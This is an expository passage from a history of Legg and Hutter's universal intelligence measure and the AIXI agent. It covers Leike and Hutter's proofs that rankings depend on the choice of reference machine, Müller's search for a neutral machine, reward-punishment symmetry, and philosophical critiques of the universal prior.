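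## 2015: Proofs that the ranking depends on the reference machine

Υ weights each reward rule by the length of its program, which depends on the reference machine. Hibbard had already shown that on some machines a single environment determines almost the whole ranking. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen machine can also cause poor performance by AIXI, the agent that is supposed to score highest. They also proved that any computable agent can score close to the maximum on some machine. Hutter had himself invented AIXI and helped define Υ.

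### Why a predictor recovers from a bad machine

Solomonoff's predictor depends on the reference machine too, but the damage is limited. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, the priors that two universal machines *U* and *V* give to a string never differ by more than constant factors:

$$c\cdot M_U(x)\le M_V(x)\le C\cdot M_U(x)$$

The factors may be large, but enough evidence outweighs them. Suppose a machine gives a wrong rule 128 times the weight of the right one. If the right rule predicts every bit with certainty and the wrong one gives each bit a probability of one half, each new bit halves that ratio, and the two rules have equal weight after seven bits. For any deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine adds only a constant to the upper bound on the number of wrong predictions.

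Υ has a similar property, but it is of little use for ranking agents. If a change of machine reduces no environment's weight by more than a factor of 1,024, it reduces no agent's score by more than that factor, because the score is a sum of weights times values. But one agent's score could still fall from 0.5 to 0.0005 while another's rises, so their order could reverse.

AIXI has a further problem. It updates its weights as a predictor does, but it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If two environments give the same results for those actions but different results for an action that AIXI never tries, their relative weights never change. AIXI therefore keeps whatever belief about that action the reference machine led it to hold.

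### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI could correct such a belief by trying the action, but it does this only when it expects the information to bring more reward than the trial loses. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second gives nothing at first but may later start to give 1 in every round. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) has an example with a prior that suits this case. With probability 1/2 the change never comes, and with probability 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) it comes in round *i*, counting from 0. The discount is 0.9 per round.

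At the start, the second button already works with probability 1/4, so it is worth trying. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the change is still to come is only 1/103. If another try fails, the agent loses 0.5. If it succeeds, the agent gains an extra 0.5 in this round and every later one, which is worth 5 after discounting. The expected gain is less than 0.05 and the expected loss is almost 0.5, so the agent stops trying. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing about the second button while it presses the first. If the change comes in round 150, the agent will get only half the available reward from then on.

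Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would, on average and in the long run, act optimally in every computable environment. Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved this in 2010 for any fixed prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short version of the argument:

1. In one environment, staying put earns 1/2 in every round. Exploring leads to a detour without reward, so long that an agent that sets out in round *t* has a value of at most 1/*t*.
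2. Suppose AIXI explored there infinitely often. Its forecasts for its own behaviour become accurate, so at late rounds it would set out on a detour knowing that its value was close to 0.
3. But this environment never makes a wrong prediction, so its weight never falls below the starting weight *w*. AIXI can therefore always expect at least *w*/2 from staying put.
4. Close to 0 is less than *w*/2, so AIXI would not set out. It must stop exploring at some point.
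5. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards exploring leads to a reward of 1 in every round. AIXI never finds out, and its value stays 1/2 below the best possible.

Orseau called this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually treats its present strategy as good enough. The argument works on every reference machine. But it only shows that AIXI fails in some environments, and an agent can fail in some environments and still have the highest average.

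### Mixing in a favoured environment

AIXI does explore for a time in Orseau's argument. Leike and Hutter found priors under which it may never explore at all. They started from a lemma about mixtures. Take any universal mixture ξ, any environment ρ in the class, and two rational numbers *q* and *q′* that add up to at most 1, with *q* above 0 and *q′* not below it. Then

$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

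is also a universal mixture. To see why, look at the weights. Every environment keeps a fraction *q* of its old weight, and ρ gets an extra *q′*. All the weights are still positive and still add up to at most 1, and "universal" requires nothing more. (The starting prior must also be one that a program can approximate from below.)

So a weighting can give 99% of the weight to one chosen environment, share the remaining 1% among all the others, and still be universal. Hibbard did much the same when he gave one environment a one-bit program. The lemma allows this for any environment and any share of the weight.

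### A machine on which actions make no difference

The *indifference prior* is for an agent that chooses between two actions in each of a fixed number of rounds, *m*. On the reference machine that produces this prior, every program begins with *m* extra bits, one for each round. If a round's bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program.

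With a lifetime of one round, a program that rewards pressing left has two versions of equal length, the original and one with the buttons swapped, which rewards pressing right. The same goes for every other program, so left and right have the same expected reward. With *m* rounds, each program has $2^m$ versions. Whatever series of actions the agent takes, the swaps turn it into every possible series exactly once, so the probabilities of the observations and rewards don't depend on what the agent does.

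Every agent then has the same Υ, so every agent is optimal. AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. Hibbard reached a similar result by giving equal weight to every environment in a finite set, but here the prior covers every computable environment and the weights still fall as programs get longer.

The machine has to be built for a particular lifetime, because if the agent lives one round longer, its action in that round can matter again. The interpreter for the original machine is also *m* bits long, and Leike and Hutter called the machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than the agent's life. They noted that prediction has a similar weakness, though a bad machine can hurt a predictor only for a limited time. If no program is shorter than 1,000 bits, for example, Solomonoff's limit on errors guarantees nothing about the first 1,000 predictions.

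### A machine that punishes disobedience

The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI copy any computable agent π that the designer of the machine chooses. Leike and Hutter defined an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0, and it gives 0 in every round after that. They then mixed the two:

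$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With ε = 0.01, the weights of ν and ξ are 0.990 and 0.0099 after rescaling to sum to 1. These starting beliefs don't change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ then give the same probability to everything that happens, so each Bayesian update multiplies both weights by the same number. After a million rounds of following π, the agent is still 99% sure that deviating from it would end all future reward.

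Suppose π always guesses 0 in the Two Coins Game, and the coins land heads 80% of the time. Guessing 0 then wins 4% of the time and guessing 2 wins 64% of the time. Leike and Hutter measured value as a discounted average, so an agent that earns 0.04 in every round has a value of 0.04. The agent sees the coins fall and predicts them as well as anyone could, but it keeps guessing 0 because it believes that guessing 0 is worth 0.04 and that switching to 2 is worth only 0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 0.64, or about 0.006.

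In general, deviating can't be worth more than 0.0099, because that is the weight of ξ and no value exceeds 1. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. If the coins land heads 95% of the time, guessing 0 wins only once in 400 rounds and is worth 0.0025, while switching to 2 is worth about 0.009, so the agent switches. Its first win disproves ν, and from then on it plays as an ordinary AIXI would.

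The rigged machine that produces these beliefs can be close to the original. It can run the original machine using an interpreter of $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. To simulate the rigged machine, the original needs a description of π, ε and itself, which is short if π is simple.

Leike and Hutter listed tasks in which AIXI can fail because of such a prior. If a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI may follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. In a choice between slot machines, it may stay forever with any machine that sometimes pays. The threat doesn't work if the agent plans only one round ahead and gets a reward for each correct prediction, because it expects almost no reward from obeying π when it can see that π is about to predict the wrong bit.

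*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a third machine, aimed at AIXI*tl*, the bounded version that follows only programs whose claimed performance it can verify by formal proof. Before running a program, this machine spends some time looking for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it found one, it would output 2, an impossible value because no value exceeds 1. There is presumably no contradiction, so the machine gives the same output as the original on every program, and translating between the two takes no extra bits. But Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* can't prove that the machine will never output 2. It therefore verifies no program and has nothing to follow. Υ doesn't change on this machine, because all programs keep their lengths.

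### What happens to the scores

The highest score on Υ belongs to AIXI, and the lowest to an agent that uses the same beliefs to earn as little reward as possible. Neither score reaches 0 or 1, since some environments always give the full reward and others never give any. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI itself can score close to the minimum:

1. Start with a computable agent whose score on the original machine is close to the minimum. One exists, because a finite table can store the worst moves for all the rounds that matter.
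2. Build a machine that punishes any departure from that agent's behaviour.
3. AIXI with this machine's prior copies the bad agent for all the rounds that matter.
4. Measured on the original machine, this AIXI scores close to the minimum.

The threat has to work even on an agent that expects almost no reward, so ε must be tiny. If obeying is sometimes worth only one part in a billion, the interpreter has to be about 30 bits long instead of 7.

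One can also keep AIXI the same and change the reference machine that the measure uses. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press left. A machine can give 99% of the weight to an environment where pressing left first brings a reward of 0 forever and any other first action brings 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that does nothing but press right scores at least 0.99. This construction requires knowing only AIXI's first move, whereas Hibbard's needed a table of its moves over many rounds. On such a machine, every agent that doesn't act at random scores either at least 0.99 or at most 0.01.

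Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on some reference machine. For example, a machine could give 99% of the weight to an environment where the reward is 1 in every round until the agent does something, and 0 from then on. An agent that does nothing scores at least 0.99 on this machine, and one that acts in the first round scores at most 0.01. Leike and Hutter proved that, for agents with a finite lifetime, for every policy there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal one. "AIXI" therefore refers to a family of agents, which can behave in any way if their lifetime is finite.

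### Every agent is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality seemed to avoid this problem because its definition contains no weights. In 2014, Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* still counted Pareto optimality in favour of universal AI, though he added that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car operated by such a system, because it would start without any knowledge of our world.

Leike and Hutter gave a short proof that every agent is Pareto optimal. Suppose a rival does at least as well as agent π in every environment and better in at least one. The two must then act differently after some history. An environment can reproduce the first such history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. π does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because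 it contains only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter called such environments the "buddies" of π.

So an agent that does nothing and an agent that always guesses 0 are both Pareto optimal. AIXI's Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer it to other agents.

By the same construction, if two deterministic agents ever act differently in the same situation, the first scores higher under one universal prior and the second scores higher under another. Suppose they first act differently in round 10. One environment rewards the first agent's choice forever, and another rewards the second's. With a discount of 0.9, about 39% of the total value comes from round 10 onward. By the mixing lemma, some universal prior gives the first environment 99% of the weight, so the first agent leads by at least 0.37. Another gives the second environment 99%, so the second agent leads by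 at least as much.

### Other kinds of optimality

Leike and Hutter checked each notion of optimality proposed for agents like AIXI. Two come from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value in every environment converges to the best value still achievable from its present situation. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so it can make serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

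| Notion | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimal | Every agent is |
| Balanced Pareto optimal | Depends on the reference machine |
| Self-optimising | No agent is, over all computable environments |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | Impossible for agents that don't act at random |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | Possible, but AIXI isn't |

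Balanced Pareto optimality is the same thing as having the highest Υ, so it depends on the machine in exactly the same way.

Lattimore and Hutter proved the impossibility in the fifth row using an environment with two buttons, "up", which always pays 1/2, and "down", which pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses. In a second environment, a long enough run of "down" presses unlocks a reward of 1 in every later round. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the best. They also showed that no deterministic computable agent is even weakly optimal, because a computable environment can contain a copy of the agent and pay 1 only when the agent's action differs from the copy's.

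Weak optimality does not depend on the reference machine, and some incomputable agents achieve it. Lattimore's BayesExp is AIXI with extra exploration. Whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time, it ignores reward and explores for a while. It is weakly optimal if its horizon doesn't grow too fast. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The probability that it falls short of the best value by any given margin goes to zero.

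But these agents take serious risks to get their guarantee. BayesExp takes actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and, as with Kim and Lee's agent, its guarantee holds even if it falls into a trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* concludes that "even asymptotic optimality dooms an agent". In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of that paper, one participant asks why researchers don't just prefer Bayesian agents. The reply is that how much a Bayesian agent explores and learns depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is optimal for some universal prior. The reply suggests giving a Bayesian agent outside help, or "parenting", and the opening post recommends leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted entity.

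Success in the long run doesn't guarantee a high Υ either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with 101 slot machines and 100 rounds of play. The first machine always pays 0.99, one of the other 100 always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent that doesn't know which machine is best stays with the first and earns 1 less in total than it would have on the best machine. Thompson sampling, which succeeds in the long run, tries about 50 machines before it finds the best and so earns about 50 less. The Bayesian agent's caution gives it a higher Υ, but how cautious a Bayesian agent is depends on the reference machine.

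### Choosing a machine chooses the goals

Each environment includes its own rule for rewards, so the weights on environments are also weights on goals. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's prior as assigning probabilities to each computable environment *and reward function*, and claim only that no other agent gets more reward "under this prior". If someone chooses the dogmatic machine, nearly all the weight goes to the goal of doing what π does, so the choice of machine specifies a goal even though the formula for Υ doesn't.

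Even a less extreme choice of machine has this effect. In the example with 20 lamps, an arbitrary pattern had about a millionth of the weight of "all lamps on". On a machine with that pattern built into its instructions, the two goals could have equal weight. A designer who included the pattern for another purpose would change the measure unintentionally.

A comment under *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong post about these results, points out that a prior and a utility function are hard to tell apart. An agent that maximises the sum of probability times utility makes the same choices if one factor doubles and the other halves. Similarly, in Υ, an environment with a weight of 1/4 and a total reward of at most 0.5 adds as much to an agent's score as one with a weight of 1/8 that gives twice the reward for the same behaviour. A higher weight can therefore mean either that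 a goal is more likely to come up or that it matters more, without changing the score.

Where mistakes do little harm, a defender of Υ can rightly answer that the machine's choice of goals matters little to a flexible agent. An agent that finds any lamp pattern by trial and error, for example, does well whichever pattern has the most weight. But the rigged machines put their weight on environments in which one wrong move is final, so an agent can't learn the goal by trying. A prior restricted to environments where an agent can always return to any earlier situation can't stop AIXI from doing well, whatever its weights, provided the agent's horizon keeps growing. Υ, however, covers all computable environments, including those with traps.

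### Ordinary machines

Leike and Hutter's results about Υ each show that *some* machine produces a strange ranking. They said that people should regard these machines as unnatural. A designer has to build in the favoured policy, the punishment or the scrambled buttons on purpose, and the proofs give no reason to think that an ordinary programming language contains anything similar. The proofs also don't show how two ordinary languages would rank a learning program and a chess program, or by how much the scores would differ. Legg and Veness's results with BF are mildly encouraging, but they tried only variations on one language.

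The proofs remove an argument for the measure. Before 2015, a supporter could say that the choice of reference machine mattered little because AIXI was provably optimal on any of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that AIXI is "a *relative* theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of the prior" until someone finds new arguments for its optimality. Leike and Hutter still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI.

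Anyone who wants to keep Υ as an absolute measure therefore has to say which reference machines are acceptable. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter granted that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, and another asked for a definition of it. Some definitions had been proposed before 2015 and more have followed, but the theorems rule out accepting every universal machine.

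## 2010–2026: The search for a neutral reference machine

A million tosses of a fair coin produce a string that almost certainly has no short program. On an ordinary universal machine, a random program prints this string with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But anyone who has seen the string can build a second universal machine that prints it when the program is a single 0. If the program starts with a 1, the second machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. A random program on the second machine prints the string with probability greater than one half.

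*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) starts from this pair of machines. Most people would call the first natural and the second contrived, but both are universal, and nothing in the theory favors either. Müller looked for a mathematical reason to prefer one.

### Machines that imitate one another

Müller suggested that unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate, based on the length of the interpreters that let one machine imitate another. The contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs a description of a million random bits to imitate the contrived one.

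He turned this into a random walk. After a universal machine has read one bit, it treats the rest of its input exactly as some other machine would, so reading a bit amounts to moving from one machine to another. The walk starts at any universal machine, follows a coin toss for each bit, and takes only steps that lead to universal machines. If in the long run it spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started, these shares, called a stationary distribution, would be natural weights for the machines. If the walk had only the two machines above to visit, it would leave the contrived one at the first step and almost never return. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give a complexity that does not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

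Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses a series of machines that he compared to a computer virus. The first reads one bit, the second two, the third three, and so on. If all the bits are 0, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine. The chances of escape are therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a walk that starts at the first machine has a chance of ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29, of never escaping. In the long run, the probability of finding a walk at any particular machine goes to zero.

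Some smaller sets of machines do have stationary shares. In Müller's example, every machine resets to one chosen universal machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. If the string has ten bits, the chosen machine has a share of at least 1/1,024. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and different choices give different shares.

Müller also gave a more general argument, based on renaming. A computable rule that exchanges outputs, for instance by swapping the million coin tosses with the string 0, can be applied to everything every machine prints. The renamed machines imitate one another with exactly the same interpreters as the originals, so each would need the same share as its original. Since there are infinitely many renamings, infinitely many machines would have the same positive share, and the total could not be 1. Müller concluded that any attempt to remove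 the dependence on the machine will leave at least this ambiguity. The ambiguity is serious for Υ because a renaming can exchange chess with some trivial environment and so exchange their weights.

The argument is convincing against any criterion based only on how machines simulate one another. It is weaker against criteria based on a machine's internal structure, such as Legg and Hutter's suggestion to limit the number of states and symbols, because a machine usually needs extra states to carry out a renaming. But counting states assumes that the Turing machine is the right model of computation to use. Other models have their own smallest machines, and nobody has shown that these would all give similar weights.

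### Short interpreters and simple machines

A more modest proposal accepts a machine only if it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter considered this after constructing their bad priors. A limit of a few dozen bits on interpreter length would exclude the machine with scrambled buttons for any agent that lives 1,000 rounds, but it could admit the machine that punishes disobedience, which may need only 7 bits to run the original.

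Even a very tight limit on interpreter length guarantees little about how agents rank. If both interpreters have at most 3 bits, changing the reference machine may change each agent's score by a factor of up to 8. Two agents can then swap places unless one scores more than 64 times as much as the other, which will rarely happen when all scores lie between 0 and 1.

The larger problem is that a limit on interpreters needs a standard machine to measure from. If the standard machine is rigged, the limit admits machines that resemble it and may exclude ordinary ones. Leike and Hutter concluded that the proposal "just pushes the choice" to another machine. Requiring a whole group of machines to have short interpreters for one another doesn't help either, because renaming the outputs of the whole group produces another group whose interpreters are just as short.

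Legg and Hutter hoped that the choice among simple machines would at least make little difference when comparing capable agents. This has some theoretical support. An agent that earned at least 90% of the achievable reward in every environment would have at least 90% of the top score on every machine, because the score is a weighted sum of rewards across environments. Two such agents could still rank differently on different machines, but their scores would never differ by more than 10% of the top score. However, the heaven-and-hell environments prevent any agent from doing this well everywhere.

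The experimental evidence is limited. AIQ and C-test ONE both gave fairly stable rankings, but AIQ varied a single language, and C-test ONE had no actions or rewards. Nobody seems to have compared the same agents on two unrelated universal machines.

### Treating rewards and punishments alike

Leike and Hutter had asked what properties a good reference machine should have besides being universal. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, proposed that it should also treat rewards and punishments alike.

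They allowed rewards between −1 and 1 and admitted only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward also lies between −1 and 1. An agent's dual does what the agent would do if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. The dual of a clever reward-seeker is therefore an equally clever punishment-seeker. An environment's dual sends the opposite rewards. Replacing both the agent and the environment by their duals changes the sign of the total reward and nothing else:

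$$V^{\bar\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Suppose an environment gives 0.01 for pressing left and −0.01 for pressing right, in each of 100 rounds. In its dual, left gives −0.01 and right gives 0.01. A learner tries left first, stays with it if the reward is positive, and otherwise switches.

| Agent | Environment | Dual environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Learner's dual | −0.98 | −1 | −0.99 |
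| Agent that always presses left | 1 | −1 | 0 |

These averages depend on both environments having the same weight. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the agent that always presses left would average 0.5 without responding to anything. Alexander and Hutter therefore wanted a reference machine on which every environment has the same complexity as its dual.

They showed how to modify any universal machine to achieve this, given a suitable way of encoding histories as bits. On the new machine, every program starts with a bit called POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before. After NEG, it reverses the signs of the rewards in the history before the program reads them, and of the rewards that the program outputs. Every program for an environment therefore has a counterpart of the same length for the dual environment. Legg and Veness had used the same technique in AIQ.

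Alexander and Hutter proved that on such a machine an agent and its dual always have opposite scores, $\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=-\Upsilon(\pi)$. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same when their signs change, so it is its own dual and its score must be 0. This applies to the left-presser, a brick, and Deep Blue, which would keep trying to win at chess in an environment that punished winning.

They also argued informally that a good measure should be symmetric. An agent could toss a coin at the start of its life and from then on behave as π if it lands heads and as π's dual if it lands tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its own dual but makes no real difference to it, so its natural score is 0. If its score is the average of the scores of π and π's dual, those two scores must be negatives of each other.

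An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework is a rule that turns histories into action probabilities, so it cannot pick one of two agents at random to imitate and privately remember the choice. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), Alexander, Du and colleagues defined a mixture agent that infers from its past actions which of the two it has probably been imitating, and weights its next action accordingly. For example, an equal mixture of "always left" and "always right" presses each button with probability ½ in the first round and then repeats its first choice for ever. They proved that the expected reward of a mixture is always the weighted average of its members' expected rewards.

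This made it possible to prove that two versions of symmetry are equivalent. Under weak symmetry, every agent that is its own dual scores 0. Under strong symmetry, every agent's score is the opposite of its dual's. Strong symmetry implies weak symmetry directly. In the other direction, an equal mixture of π and its dual is its own dual, so weak symmetry gives it a score of 0, and

$$\tfrac12\Upsilon(\pi)+\tfrac12\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=0.$$

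Alexander and colleagues took the equivalence as some justification for considering symmetry desirable in itself. This is reasonable, but weak symmetry applies to more than agents that ignore reward. An agent that seeks out extreme rewards, whether good or bad, is also its own dual, so it too must score 0. Finding extreme rewards may take considerable skill, and someone who wants to measure skill might not accept that score.

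Symmetry also bears on the question of goals. The punishment-seeker in the table is as capable as the learner, but it has the lowest average. Alexander and Hutter considered using the absolute value of Υ, so that both would score 0.99, and noted that this would fit the orthogonality thesis better. They compared the punishment-seeker to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They considered Υ and its absolute value equally valid measures. Taking the absolute value only helps agents whose goal is the exact opposite of reward. An agent that wants to press left still scores 0 if its actions don't depend on reward, however cleverly it would defend its access to the button.

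### Which bad machines symmetry excludes

Symmetry removes some of the strangest rankings. On one of the rigged machines, an agent that did nothing scored at least 0.99. On a symmetric machine, each environment that rewards idleness has an equally weighted dual that punishes it just as much, so the idle agent scores 0. No agent that ignores reward can rank near the top on such a machine.

Even when an environment and its dual have equal weight, an agent that barely responds to reward can score highly. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.01, then a final reward of 0.99 if the agent next presses left or −0.99 if it presses right. Its dual reverses the sign of every reward. A rigid agent that presses left for ever if the first reward is positive, and right for ever if it is negative, earns 1 in the first environment and 0.98 in the dual. An agent that starts by trying left in both, intending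 to learn from the result, earns 1 and −1. If the two environments share 99% of the weight equally, the rigid agent scores at least 0.97 and the second agent scores close to 0.

Other symmetries can remove this example. Alexander and Hutter leave as an exercise the proof that a machine can also be built so that renaming the actions throughout an environment, such as exchanging left and right, does not change the environment's complexity. The rigid agent's gains and losses then cancel too. But adding too many symmetries makes the measure useless. Allowing the names of the actions to change separately in every round produces the machine with scrambled buttons, on which every agent has the same score. Adding the POS and NEG bits to that machine only fixes that score at 0.

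The dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a chosen policy by threatening it with hell, also survives the symmetry requirement. Suppose the policy is "always guess 0" in the Two Coins Game, which earns 0.04 a round with heavily biased coins, and hell now means a reward of −1 in every round. Symmetry requires an equally weighted environment in which the same disobedience gives a reward of 1 in every round. If these two environments have 99% of the weight between them, they contribute 0 to the expected reward for disobeying, and all the others contribute at most 0.01. AIXI still expects 0.04 from obeying, so it keeps guessing 0.

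Symmetry narrows the choice of machine only a little, because the construction makes any universal machine symmetric with one extra bit. If two machines differ on whether chess or gardening is simpler, their symmetric versions will still differ.

### Performing well eventually on any machine

Another approach accepts that the reference machine is arbitrary and looks for an agent that will overcome this. One example is BayesExp, a version of AIXI that explores whenever it expects to learn more than a shrinking threshold. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, explains that the threshold applies to how much the agent expects its beliefs about the environment to change if it acts purely to learn.

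This defeats the dogmatic prior because the agent ignores the possible loss of reward when deciding whether to explore. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell and gives the remaining 1% to the ordinary mixture. Finding out which is right would give it about 0.08 bits of information, so BayesExp disobeys once the threshold is below 0.08. If the agent gives only one part in a billion to the ordinary mixture, it would gain about 0.00000003 bits, and it may obey for an extremely long time before the threshold gets that low. The choice of reference machine therefore still affects how long the agent takes to learn, though it no longer determines whether the agent learns at all.

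BayesExp is only weakly asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists another agent, Inq, as strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount is geometric or similar. Simpler ways of exploring, such as taking occasional random actions, have problems in environments that change over time.

BayesExp's exploration can be dangerous. In one example, it tests a threat that it considers 99% likely to be real, and if the threat is real, it gets no reward from then on. The guarantee of asymptotic optimality still holds in such a trap, which is why *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) warns that it "has to be taken with a grain of salt". The paper's proofs also give no rate of convergence. It describes Thompson sampling's exploration as more oriented towards reward than that of BayesExp, which seeks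 information for its own sake.

None of this removes Υ's dependence on the reference machine. An agent either has weak asymptotic optimality or lacks it, and no deterministic computable agent has it. Performance after unlimited time can't rank a chess program, a mouse and a person. It also leaves out the reward an agent loses by taking longer to overcome the bias of its reference machine, which a measure of intelligence ought to count.

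### Philosophers on the universal prior

Legg and Hutter justified their weights by Ockham's razor, and some writers have claimed that Solomonoff's theory justifies the razor in turn. Its predictor gives more weight to short programs and learns every computable pattern, so preferring simplicity seems to be a reliable way to learn. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) concluded that this argument does not justify the razor. He argued that the predictor's defining feature is its assumption that patterns are computable, or "effective", and that its supposed preference for simplicity is better understood as that assumption.

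*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out a bound on how much worse a mixture of predictors can do than any one of them. Each predictor is scored by its bits of surprise, so a correct forecast made with probability ½ adds one bit and one made with probability ¼ adds two. If a mixture gives a predictor an initial weight *w*, the mixture's total on any sequence is at most $-\log_2 w$ bits higher than that predictor's. With a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits. The proof needs only that the mixture is a sum containing *w* times the predictor's probability, so the bound holds for every set of positive weights, including one that gives a 1,000-bit program more weight than a 10-bit program. The guarantee therefore comes from including all computable patterns, not from favoring simple ones.

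The assumption that the world is computable is also substantive. Sterkenburg considers a weaker assumption, that nature may be uncomputable but any prediction method we could use is computable. The ideal predictor then only has to do about as well as every computable one. The mixture of all computable predictors does this, but Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that the mixture can't itself be computable, so it isn't a method that anyone could use. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by choosing at each step a bit that the predictor considered no more than 50% likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

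Two common defences of the universal prior are hard to combine. Defenders answer the charge that the prior is subjective by saying that the forecasts of any two universal machines converge as data accumulate, and the charge that it is incomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. But different computable approximations do not always converge with one another, so someone who relies on an approximation can't also rely on convergence to remove the subjectivity.

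According to Sterkenburg, the "Bayesian establishment view" is that no prior is universal. On this view, rationality requires people to hold coherent beliefs and update them on evidence, but their starting beliefs express assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, so it is unsurprising that Υ depends on the reference machine. Alexander and Hutter suggested that the dependence might even be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence and one could measure, say, chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments have short programs. Alexander and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, any measure based on a weighted average over environments amounts to performance in one specially built environment, which makes choosing a machine much like choosing a single test.

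Anyone may choose the reference machine, and changing it can reverse which of two agents ranks as more intelligent. The choice therefore matters more than the choice between metres and feet, which never affects which of two tables is longer.

### Leaving the choice to data

By 2026 Legg and Hutter had conceded part of this in a paper with Genewein and colleagues. They note that the choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, but write that in practice it "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance". They were discussing the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. Excluding some worlds altogether would require strong assumptions, and they describe choosing a different universal machine as a softer way to change the emphasis among worlds.

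They suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a predictor or agent on all of it. A model trained on many kinds of sequences learns which patterns are common and can apply this to new sequences. It then approximates a Bayesian predictor whose prior comes from the data instead of from an arbitrary reference machine.

This is sensible for building an agent, because enough evidence outweighs a predictor's bad starting weights. Data can even help with the dogmatic prior, which an AIXI agent on its own never escapes as long as obeying it is rewarded. Records of what happened when others disobeyed would be evidence about an action the agent has never tried, if it expects the same consequences for itself.

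Deriving the weights in Υ from data replaces the choice of reference machine with a choice of data. Weights based on a large collection of text, games and laboratory records would favor environments that resemble those sources, which would probably bring Υ closer to what people mean by intelligence than weights from an arbitrary machine would. But a different collection would give different weights, and someone has to decide which sources are interesting.

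## 2010–2026: Measures tied to human tasks, and the definition's present use

Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that their equation captured machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense". Many critics think it is too broad. Almost none of the environments in the sum resemble human settings such as a kitchen or a courtroom, so a high average over all of them may be poor evidence of how useful an agent would be in our world. Those who accept this objection must decide which tasks should count instead.

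### Weighting goals by relevance

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a definition that avoided two faults, which *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009) calls excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defined "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a probability distribution over both. In the notation of Υ, the idea amounts to

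$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} P(\mu,g)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}$$

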